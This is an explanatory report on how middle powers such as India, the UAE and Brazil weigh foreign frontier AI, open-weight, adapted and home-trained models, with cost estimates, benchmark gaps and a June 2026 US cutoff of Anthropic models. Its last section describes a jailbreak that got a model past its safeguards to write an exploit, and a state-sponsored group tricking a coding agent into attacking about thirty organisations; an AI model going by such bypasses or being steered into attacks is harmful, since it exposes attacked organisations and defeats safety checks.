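# How middle powers choose between foreign frontier AI models and domestic sovereign models

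## What is a middle power in AI, and what is it choosing between?

General-purpose AI models can write, translate, summarise, produce computer code and answer questions on almost any subject, whereas older AI systems did one fixed job. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the best ones. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts 90 percent of the computing power needed for the most advanced models in those two countries. Every other government that wants AI in its hospitals, tax offices or army has to decide where the model will come from. It can pay a foreign company for access, download a published foreign model, retrain such a model for local use, or train one at home. India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa all face this decision.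 Each has influence in its region, but none has a company at the front of the field.

### From raw text to a running service

The options differ in who holds what at each stage of a model's life. CNAS details how A.X K1 went through all the stages. A consortium led by the South Korean telecom company SK Telecom produced the model in late 2025 with government support.

The consortium began with about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from web pages, code, books and Korean PDF documents, plus some artificially generated material. The model, A.X K1, is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and A.X K1 has 519 billion weights.

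In pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. After enough repetitions, the weights hold grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. Pretraining A.X K1 took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market. Pretraining is usually the most expensive stage, and it produces a large file of numbers, which are the weights.

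A pretrained model only continues the text it is given. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then reward better answers over worse ones. They make most of their alignment choices at this stage, deciding what the model should value, say, refuse and obey. SK Telecom's team also used post-training to let users switch between quick answers and longer step-by-step "thinking". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used. Earlier gains came mostly from making models bigger.

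Inference is running a trained model to get answers. Every question uses chips and electricity, so the need for both continues as long as the service is up. A government that owns a model's weights but has no chips can't run the model on its own.

A.X K1 is an open-weight model because SK Telecom put its weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most models people call "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer keeps back the training data and the training pipeline. It also stresses that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one, and after release cannot watch what people do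 with the model or make them install a fix. This loss of control worries safety researchers but appeals to a government afraid of losing access.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given moment, so models lose the label as better ones appear. California's Senate Bill 53 instead uses a fixed threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations of training. This is a rough proxy for capability, since models can now also gain ability from the computing power used to run them after training. A.X K1 is not a frontier model by either definition. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) places every domestically trained model in the index far behind the frontier.

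### Which countries count

"Middle power" is an old term in international relations, and scholars there never agreed on what it means. Writers on AI have used it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, think that defining the term by wealth leaves out important countries. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the paper's sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. The paper therefore defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model during development, but whose market, regional influence or rules give it some control over how people use the model.

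France and Canada are borderline cases under this definition. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but their estimated computing power falls below the Californian threshold, so both countries stay in the group. One large enough training run by Mistral would remove France. Indonesia is not among the twenty jurisdictions, but the team chose its sample partly for regional spread and partly for the languages its members could read, so Indonesia's absence does not imply that it fails the definition. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes Indonesia under a looser definition, which covers countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops.

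These countries have little in common beyond their position. The CNAS index includes an Abu Dhabi government cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, as well as a shared computing facility at the University of Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million. Indonesia, with over 280 million people, is a much larger market than the UAE, but Chatham House finds that gaps in skills and literacy limit how much AI Indonesians can use.

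Middle powers also differ in their alliances. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, Tony Blair Institute, 2026) describes how the UAE secured access to advanced American computing by accepting US export controls and limits on its work with China. A country needs something to offer in such a deal. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo from a June 2026 workshop, says Washington wants India's data and Brazil's energy, and finds it unclear what a country without such an asset could offer.

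### Four ways to get a model

With licensed access, a government or company pays to use a model that stays on the supplier's servers or a cloud company's. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many versions that big American firms now sell. Some clouds keep data in the customer's country and let the customer hold the encryption keys. Others run on American technology under a local operator, such as France's S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls and which uses Google's cloud. Military and intelligence customers can buy installations with no outside connection. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers governments local hosting and versions customised for their languages and public services, but the buyer can neither inspect nor modify the underlying model. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court against any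 order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues sensibly read this as an admission that local controls do not put a service beyond American jurisdiction.

A country can also download a foreign open-weight model and run it on its own hardware. The developer then plays no part in day-to-day operation, but the model's answers still reflect the developer's alignment choices until someone modifies the model.

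In adaptation, a local team trains a downloaded model further on its own data. Most government-backed model projects that disclose a base model are adaptations. CNAS could identify the base for 25 projects, and 14 of those use Llama, from the American company Meta. Mistral, Google and China's Alibaba supply most of the rest.

Home training means pretraining the model domestically as well. It is by far the most expensive route, and so far it has produced models weaker than those at the frontier. CNAS counted 21 such projects in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. Home training is not always clearly distinct from adaptation. Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, had direct technical support from the Chinese laboratory 01.AI and is reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese base model.

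The table shows who controls what, on the assumption that the last three options run on hardware inside the country.

| | Licensed access | Foreign open-weight model, run locally | Adapted model | Home-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Supplier or cloud company | Local operator, on imported chips | Local operator, on imported chips | Local operator, on imported chips |
| Weights | Supplier | Local operator holds a copy | Local operator holds a changed copy | Home developer |
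| Alignment choices | Supplier, with some room to customise | Foreign developer | Foreign developer, then local team | Home developer |
| Data users enter | Supplier, within contract and law | Local operator | Local operator | Local operator |
| Off-switch | Supplier and its government | Local operator | Local operator | Local operator |

"Imported" is an important qualifier in the top row. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and a national data centre full of its chips moves a country's dependence from an American cloud to an American chip designer. The bottom row also has a limit, because the developer can stop publishing new models, even though nobody abroad can delete those already downloaded. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article, takes recent decisions at Meta and Alibaba as signs that the supply of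 open models may be tightening.

The entries can also change. If a ministry runs an open-weight model on a rented foreign cloud, a foreign provider controls the chips and can shut the model off, as with a licensed model. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, add that a model can start out under domestic control and lose some of it later, as updates and links to outside services reintroduce foreign dependencies.

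### What "sovereign" means

Governments and companies describe every column of that table as "sovereign". Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) separates a "harder" meaning, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which a government keeps some strategic control over its dependencies. Earlier campaigns for internet, data and digital sovereignty never settled on a definition either, though they justified secure 5G networks, requirements to keep data in the country, and tighter procurement rules.

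Under the strict definition of sovereignty, a state is sovereign to the degree that it builds, owns and can reproduce the whole chain of technology. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes this as the dominant view. Only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China come near that standard. Chatham House doubts that even those two can be self-sufficient, in which case no country meets it. CNAS finds that most governments want less than this at the model level. They want to run, modify and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign firm's interface or licence terms, which an adapted version of Llama would let them do.

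Governments also use "sovereignty" more loosely. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, told governments at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that they could have sovereign AI now by adopting the American stack. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) compares the European Union with Malaysia. The EU has proposed restricting foreign clouds from sensitive work in the name of sovereignty. Malaysia also cites sovereignty, but it hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres so that it can leave either provider.

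Some of the confusion about what "sovereign AI" means comes from the companies selling it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience in 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". According to Meinhardt and colleagues, sales under that heading now bring in roughly $30 billion, about 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) warn that sellers may end up defining "sovereignty" for their customers. They borrow four senses of the word from political theory: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outside powers, and recognition by other states. A data-storage law, a national cloud, a model for the national language and a seat in an AI alliance can therefore each properly be called sovereignty.

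Singh and Sengupta try to turn it into a quantity:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

Here D, C, M and N measure, from 0 to 1, a country's control over data, computing infrastructure and models, and the fit of AI with its own languages and values. The four weights, w, add up to one. M contains an extra term proportional to D times C, because control over models is hard to get when either data or computing power is lacking. The formula is useful mainly for showing where people disagree. The weights are a political choice, so two countries with identical assets can get different scores. A government that cares mostly about N can be content with an adapted foreign model, while one that cares mostly about C will want its own data centres and perhaps its own chips. It is therefore hard to interpret the announcement of a "sovereign model" without knowing whether a domestic team trained the model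 or adapted someone else's.

### Why governments want control

Security is the motive governments state most readily. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data, including data stored abroad. In a November 2025 white paper, the Canadian government warned about foreign legal claims on data in Canada.

Language and culture come up nearly as often. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models are meant to serve the country's many languages. Yew and colleagues trace part of South Korea's push for national models to an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 that described ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed with Japan, contradicting the South Korean government's position. Chatham House notes that authoritarian governments share this motive because they worry about what a foreign model might tell their citizens.

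Middle powers also have industrial goals. Vietnam wants to be a regional centre for AI, and Japan wants AI to raise productivity as its workforce shrinks. The UAE has used the rivalry between Washington and Beijing to attract investment.

Countries also fear being cut off from foreign models, which CNAS gives as the reason more of them are training models from scratch. That fear grew in June 2026, when the US government blocked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to the Stanford FSI memo, the reaction abroad was mostly about an American "kill switch" and much less about the dangerous abilities the episode had revealed. Large shared dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons rarely come up in sovereignty debates.

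Different motives favor different options. A government worried about language can often make do with an adapted model. One worried about the CLOUD Act needs an operator outside American jurisdiction, and may care little who trained the model. One that fears being cut off needs to have the weights already, along with enough chips to run them. Only a government that wants to build an industry has a strong reason to pretrain a model at home. Stanford HAI points out that goals can also conflict. For example, strict rules on keeping data in the country strengthen the regulator but can hamper research with partners abroad.

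In practice, governments mix the options. According to the Stanford FSI memo, most will probably combine assured access to foreign models with domestic capacity as a fallback, and the hard part is deciding which uses need frontier models and which need only "good enough" AI. Many governments have not yet done this. Song and colleagues recommend domestic capacity for services that cannot stop, such as health care and national security, and foreign models for the rest.

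The Swiss canton of Ticino needed to translate confidential documents, which made using a foreign service unattractive. It took Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland and well short of the frontier, and trained it further for the job. The result translated those documents better than Meta's Llama Scout, but this comparison covers only one task and one other model, and Llama Scout was not a frontier model either. A ministry looking for security holes in its power grid's software would have more reason to pay for the best model it can get.

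## What does each option cost, and how good is the result?

Ticino didn't have to pretrain its translation model, because another Swiss team had already trained Apertus. A country that starts from nothing pays more. The computing cost is easy to estimate and, for a model of modest size, surprisingly low.

### Training a model from scratch

There is a standard rule of thumb for the amount of arithmetic in pretraining:

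operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

During training, each token passes forward through the network once, which takes about two operations per weight, or parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The learning algorithm then works backwards through the same weights, which takes about four more. In many recent models, each token passes through only a fraction of the network, so only the active weights count. Sarvam-105B, from the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, has 105 billion weights and uses about 10.3 billion of them at a time, according to *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026).

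As an illustration, take a model with 20 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^24 operations

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, around 40 percent of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, the run takes 1.25 million chip-hours and costs about $2.5 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This seems realistic, because the 73-day pretraining run for the Korean model A.X K1 used between 1.8 and 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $3.6 million to $5.4 million at the same price.

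A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, is more than fifty times larger than A.X K1's. It takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. A.X K1's cluster, even at its largest, would need more than five years to finish it, so a country would also need far more chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that a 100,000-chip cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts.

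These figures cover only the final run, which produces the released weights. Developers do most of their computing before that. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the computing used for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. The final runs took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours. The other 82 percent went to testing settings and data mixtures, to failed runs, and to ablations, in which developers remove one component to see whether it mattered. The team also used 4.9 million hours on a different, less powerful type of chip to generate artificial training data.

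Post-training needed proportionally more experiments than pretraining. Development took 68.5 percent of the compute in pretraining and more than 91 percent at every post-training stage. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter model to reason step by step used 17 times as much energy as post-training it as an ordinary assistant, mostly because the model had to generate many long practice answers. The reasoning stage still took only about 97,000 chip-hours, compared with more than a million for pretraining.

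*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives a similar breakdown of compute for a speech model called Moshi. The final run took between 0.9 and 15.5 percent of the compute, depending on the component and the training phase. Moshi's developers had 1,472 failed runs, but these used only around a tenth of the development compute, and just four took more than a year of one chip's time.

Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis of financial disclosures in which final runs also made up 10 to 23 percent of research computing at three major AI firms. If that range held for the illustrative model, its $2.5 million run would imply $11 million to $25 million in total computing costs, and the 10^26 run would imply $600 million to $1.4 billion. A national team that copies a published recipe can skip some of the experiments, so its total may be a smaller multiple of the final run's cost, but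 I would not expect any team to get that multiple close to one.

Salaries are a further cost. Woodward and Rogoyski cite modelling in which research staff account for a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model. Even well-funded researchers may still leave. Chatham House gives the example of DeepMind, a British company that Google bought for around $500 million in 2014, after which a steady stream of AI specialists left for the United States.

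Training text is another constraint. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026) compares two large public collections of web text. The English collection has more than 14 trillion words, over a thousand times the 11.17 billion words of Hindi in its multilingual counterpart. All of that Hindi would make up well under 1 percent of a 15-trillion-token training run, so a Hindi model trained at that scale has to learn mostly from other data.

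NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, an Indian research group, used machine translation to fill the gap. They translated English documents into the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, scored the translations automatically, and repaired many of the bad ones. For the twelve best-resourced languages, they used a Google model for all three steps. The resulting corpus has about 2.8 trillion tokens and is free, which saves each country from paying to collect the same text again. But the translated web pages still cover the topics their English-language authors cared about.

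### Adapting, hosting and renting

Adaptation costs much less because the base model's developer has already paid for pretraining. *Typhoon-S* (2026) describes how the ThaiLLM project took Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on 64 billion tokens of Thai. The same rule of thumb gives about 3 × 10^21 operations for this training, or roughly 2,100 chip-hours. That would cost a little over $4,000, about 600 times less than the illustrative run from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate single-digit millions of dollars for a national adapted model, so most of the money must go on people, data, experiments and testing.

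Running a model is a separate cost, and a large one for the best open-weight models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored compactly, at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, all of which must sit in the chips' fast memory before the model can serve anyone. An operator would need at least fifteen high-end Nvidia graphics cards, with 96 gigabytes each, just to load the weights. Every conversation takes up more memory, and a national service would need many such sets of cards. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

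Smaller models are far easier to host. Sarvam's compressed 105-billion-parameter model takes up 65 gigabytes and runs on one of those 96-gigabyte cards, which a bank or a ministry could keep in its own server room. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest budgeting tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a national facility that serves government and critical infrastructure, plus tens of millions a year for people who can test and operate the models.

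Licensed access has almost no entry cost. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's October price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If 100,000 civil servants each asked 20 questions on 250 working days a year, with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per question, the 500 million questions would cost $4.5 million a year at Moonshot's price, which no national data centre can match. If the same people ran software agents that used fifty times as many tokens, the bill would be $225 million, and owning chips might start to make sense on cost alone. For light use, a government that hosts its own model is mostly paying for protection against being cut off.

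### How far open-weight models trail

The case for hosting is much stronger if the model a country can download is nearly as good as the one it can rent. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days, by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

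The gap is about three months for a country willing to run a Chinese model and about six for one that insists on an American model. It grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

Other estimates of the gap differ somewhat. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. The undated analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models, on purpose or not, to questions they have seen. If so, a government should trust private tests more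 than public ones, and its own tests most.

In cybersecurity the gap is wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months in July 2026. AISI later reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that, on three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro was about level with a closed model from June, which fits the earlier estimate.

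Measuring the lag in months can understate the difference in capability. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of the earlier Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. The worst outcome for a victim is that the attacker runs their own code on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary paying customer would not get that ability either. A ministry that wants a model for defensive security work has to check what its licence will let it do.

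For everyday office work, it hardly matters that open models lag behind closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can complete tasks of a given length about four months after closed ones, and that either kind is good enough for tasks that would take a person under eight hours. The gap may grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to gain ground in repetitive automation, but sees an opening for closed labs to pull away by training directly on feedback from their users. Developers that release their weights get much less of that feedback.

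### How home-trained models score

Few independent scores exist for national models, and most of them are poor. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) found two Indian models among the 257 on sale worldwide in August, and ranked India's offering as both the cheapest and the weakest. In November, Sarvam released an upgraded version of its 105-billion-parameter model. On the company's own tests, the average score across eight conversational-agent tasks rose from 42.6 in February to 73.9, and the score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1. Sarvam also cut its blended price from $0.44 to $0.15 per million tokens. Kanchwala, in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, reports that the model's results are comparable to those of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheap, light models and well below its best.

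General benchmarks may be unfair to a model meant to know its own country. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by giving ten models multiple-choice questions in six languages. Each language had 100 to 227 questions, drawn from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over five runs for four of the models in three of the languages.

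| Model | Type | Korean | Thai | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Licensed, American | 87.6 | 72.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | Open-weight, Chinese | 55.9 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-123B | Open-weight, French | 57.2 | 56.4 | 81.2 |
| HyperClovaX | Home-trained, South Korean | 71.7 | 46.7 | 61.4 |

On questions about Korea, HyperClovaX, from the internet company Naver, beat the two open-weight models by more than 14 points, so training at home on a lot of Korean text did help. But GPT-4o, which was not built specifically for Korea, beat HyperClovaX by 16 points. In this test, a Korean ministry that could count on access to American models would have done better with GPT-4o, while one that could not would have done better with HyperClovaX than with a foreign open-weight model.

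These models date from around 2024, and open-weight models have improved greatly since, so the Korean models may have lost their advantage over foreign open-weight ones. The study's only clear case of a national model beating all others at home is Qwen2-72B on Chinese questions, which is weak evidence about middle powers.

### Why a home-trained model ages quickly

Supporters of national models can point out that training costs are falling. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rises about 49 percent a year. Together, these trends make a given level of ability about four times cheaper to train each year, so the $139 million run would cost about $33 million a year later. Woodward and Rogoyski give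 a more cautious example, in which a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. They conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model.

But the leading developers benefit from the same trends and also spend more each year. The cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and 3.5 a year since 2020. A country with a constant budget would fall further behind even though its models would improve every year.

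The price of buying that ability is falling even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls fastest just after a level of performance first appears, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. A domestically trained model that arrives a year behind the frontier therefore enters the market after most of the price drop has happened.

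Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, objected that AI companies are running at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may come from investors subsidising customers. This is a reasonable concern for a government planning ten years ahead, since subsidies end. But only a very large subsidy would explain a 13-fold fall every year for several years, and a buyer can protect itself against higher prices by keeping a copy of an open-weight model.

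A model that translates tax forms well in 2026 will translate them just as well in 2028, so its owners need to replace it only if something better is worth the switch. An older model is a disadvantage where a country competes with others who have newer ones, as in cyber defence or software. *Against Comparative Advantage*, a post by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, accepts this and still argues for national models. It proposes that countries keep buying access to American frontier models and maintain a domestic model as an "always-on fallback", which would also strengthen their position in negotiations over access. That is a coherent reason to spend the money, but a country would have to pay for an upgrade every year or so to keep the fallback from falling too far behind. Sarvam replaced its February model after nine months. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro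 three months after K3, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as the same model with more post-training, so at least some upgrades do not require a new pretraining run.

### When adaptation is enough

For most countries, the practical comparison is between training a model domestically and adapting an existing one. Nobody seems to have compared the two using the same budget, language and tests, but studies from 2025 and 2026 give some guidance.

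Adapting a model to a local language can apparently add very little in that language while leaving the model weak in others. Chae and colleagues tested two models adapted from Meta's Llama 3, each with 8 billion parameters. Typhoon, the Thai model, scored about 46 percent on the Thai exam, 27 points below GPT-4o. The Nordic model did far worse on Norwegian questions than GPT-4o, Mistral-123B or Qwen2-72B. Those gaps partly reflect size, since the better models were much larger. But Qwen2-7B, a small general model not adapted for either country, matched the small adapted models or came within a point or two of them. The Nordic model also scored below 30 percent in three of the five other languages, not much better than guessing on four-option questions.

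Newer work is more encouraging. *Typhoon-S* starts from the ThaiLLM version of Qwen3-8B and adds inexpensive post-training. The resulting model follows instructions well and is strong on Thai tasks. Since the earlier Typhoon, the project had gained 64 billion tokens of Thai to add and a base model that already handled 119 languages. The paper leaves open whether local knowledge alone is enough to help, and warns that several tests translated from other languages may favour the original Qwen model.

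In controlled experiments in twelve Indian languages, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat continued pretraining one base model on different mixtures of text. They found that adding their translated corpus to naturally written public text improved the model's knowledge and reasoning. They also measured how English performance changed as the Indian share of the training data grew, because a model can lose old skills as it learns new ones. Both results matter to a government that wants one model to handle English contracts and Tamil complaints.

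The evidence favours adapting a foreign model when there is a strong multilingual base and the country has tens of billions of tokens of its own text, which is enough to improve an existing model but too little to train a good one from scratch. The case for training a model at home is strongest for a language like Korean, where a rich local company can gather far more text than foreign developers use. Even there, the home-trained model has to beat the next generation of foreign base models as well as the current one.

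Local text and tests remain useful after any particular model is replaced. A team that has cleaned its corpus and written tests that native speakers trust can repeat a training run the size of ThaiLLM's for a few thousand dollars of computing whenever a better base model appears. If it had spent its whole budget on one pretraining run, it would have to raise that money again.

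## What can a foreign government cut off?

Countries can adapt foreign models cheaply only while companies abroad keep supplying models and chips, and foreign governments can interrupt that supply. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop serving its two most capable models to foreigners, and within hours nobody, in the US or abroad, could use them.

### The June 2026 order

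In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding security flaws in software to go on general sale. It gave the model to about 50 companies and institutions so that they could repair their own systems first. On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water, health care or communications, in over 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists fourteen of the countries, citing the Financial Times. All are rich except India, and the UAE, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are not on the list.

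On 9 June Anthropic released the next generation as two products built on one model. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with few safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screened each conversation. If a classifier detected a request about hacking or dangerous biology, the service passed it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer puts the deadline at 90 minutes.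 Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept running, so most customers dropped back one generation rather than losing service altogether.

Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost every day for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let the company supply Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners". According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the list held more than 100 American companies and agencies, and the letter did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, which is why the dates in press reports differ by a day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still negotiating Mythos access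 for its foreign partners on 30 June.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that the trouble began with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, but they disagree about how serious the jailbreak was.

The government's version comes mainly from David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the White House's AI adviser. In that version, as Rozenshtein (2026) relates it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and they turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Sacks described the jailbreak as giving users something close to a working cyber weapon. In the letter itself, Lutnick wrote that he was worried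 that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which cites a copy seen by Reuters.

These fears had some basis. A general bypass would have given anyone with a Fable subscription roughly what Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it identified with high confidence as Chinese, had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

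Anthropic gives a much less alarming account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It says that officials gave it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This revealed a few software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit. The company calls the technique a narrow jailbreak, meaning that it unlocks one specific behaviour. It says nobody has found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which would unlock a whole class of behaviours.

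The two accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic measured what the bypass had produced so far, while officials may have worried about what more skilled users could produce with it. On severity, though, most of what has come out since favours Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly supported the company. The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later thought the document that prompted the alarm was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. The fix was also modest. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it says the Commerce Department's testers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

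Anthropic itself ran the tests on other models, and the government has not published its evidence. It is unclear from the public record whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw when officials first asked.

Foreign customers had no part in this, but they got back a slightly different product, with a new classifier that blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

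### Washington and the next model

As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to start with a small group of customers that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

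OpenAI agreed, somewhat reluctantly. The preview began on 26 June, and Quartz (2026) reports that 20 partners got access. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such limited access the long-term default, partly because it keeps the best tools from "global partners who need them". OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after further government testing.

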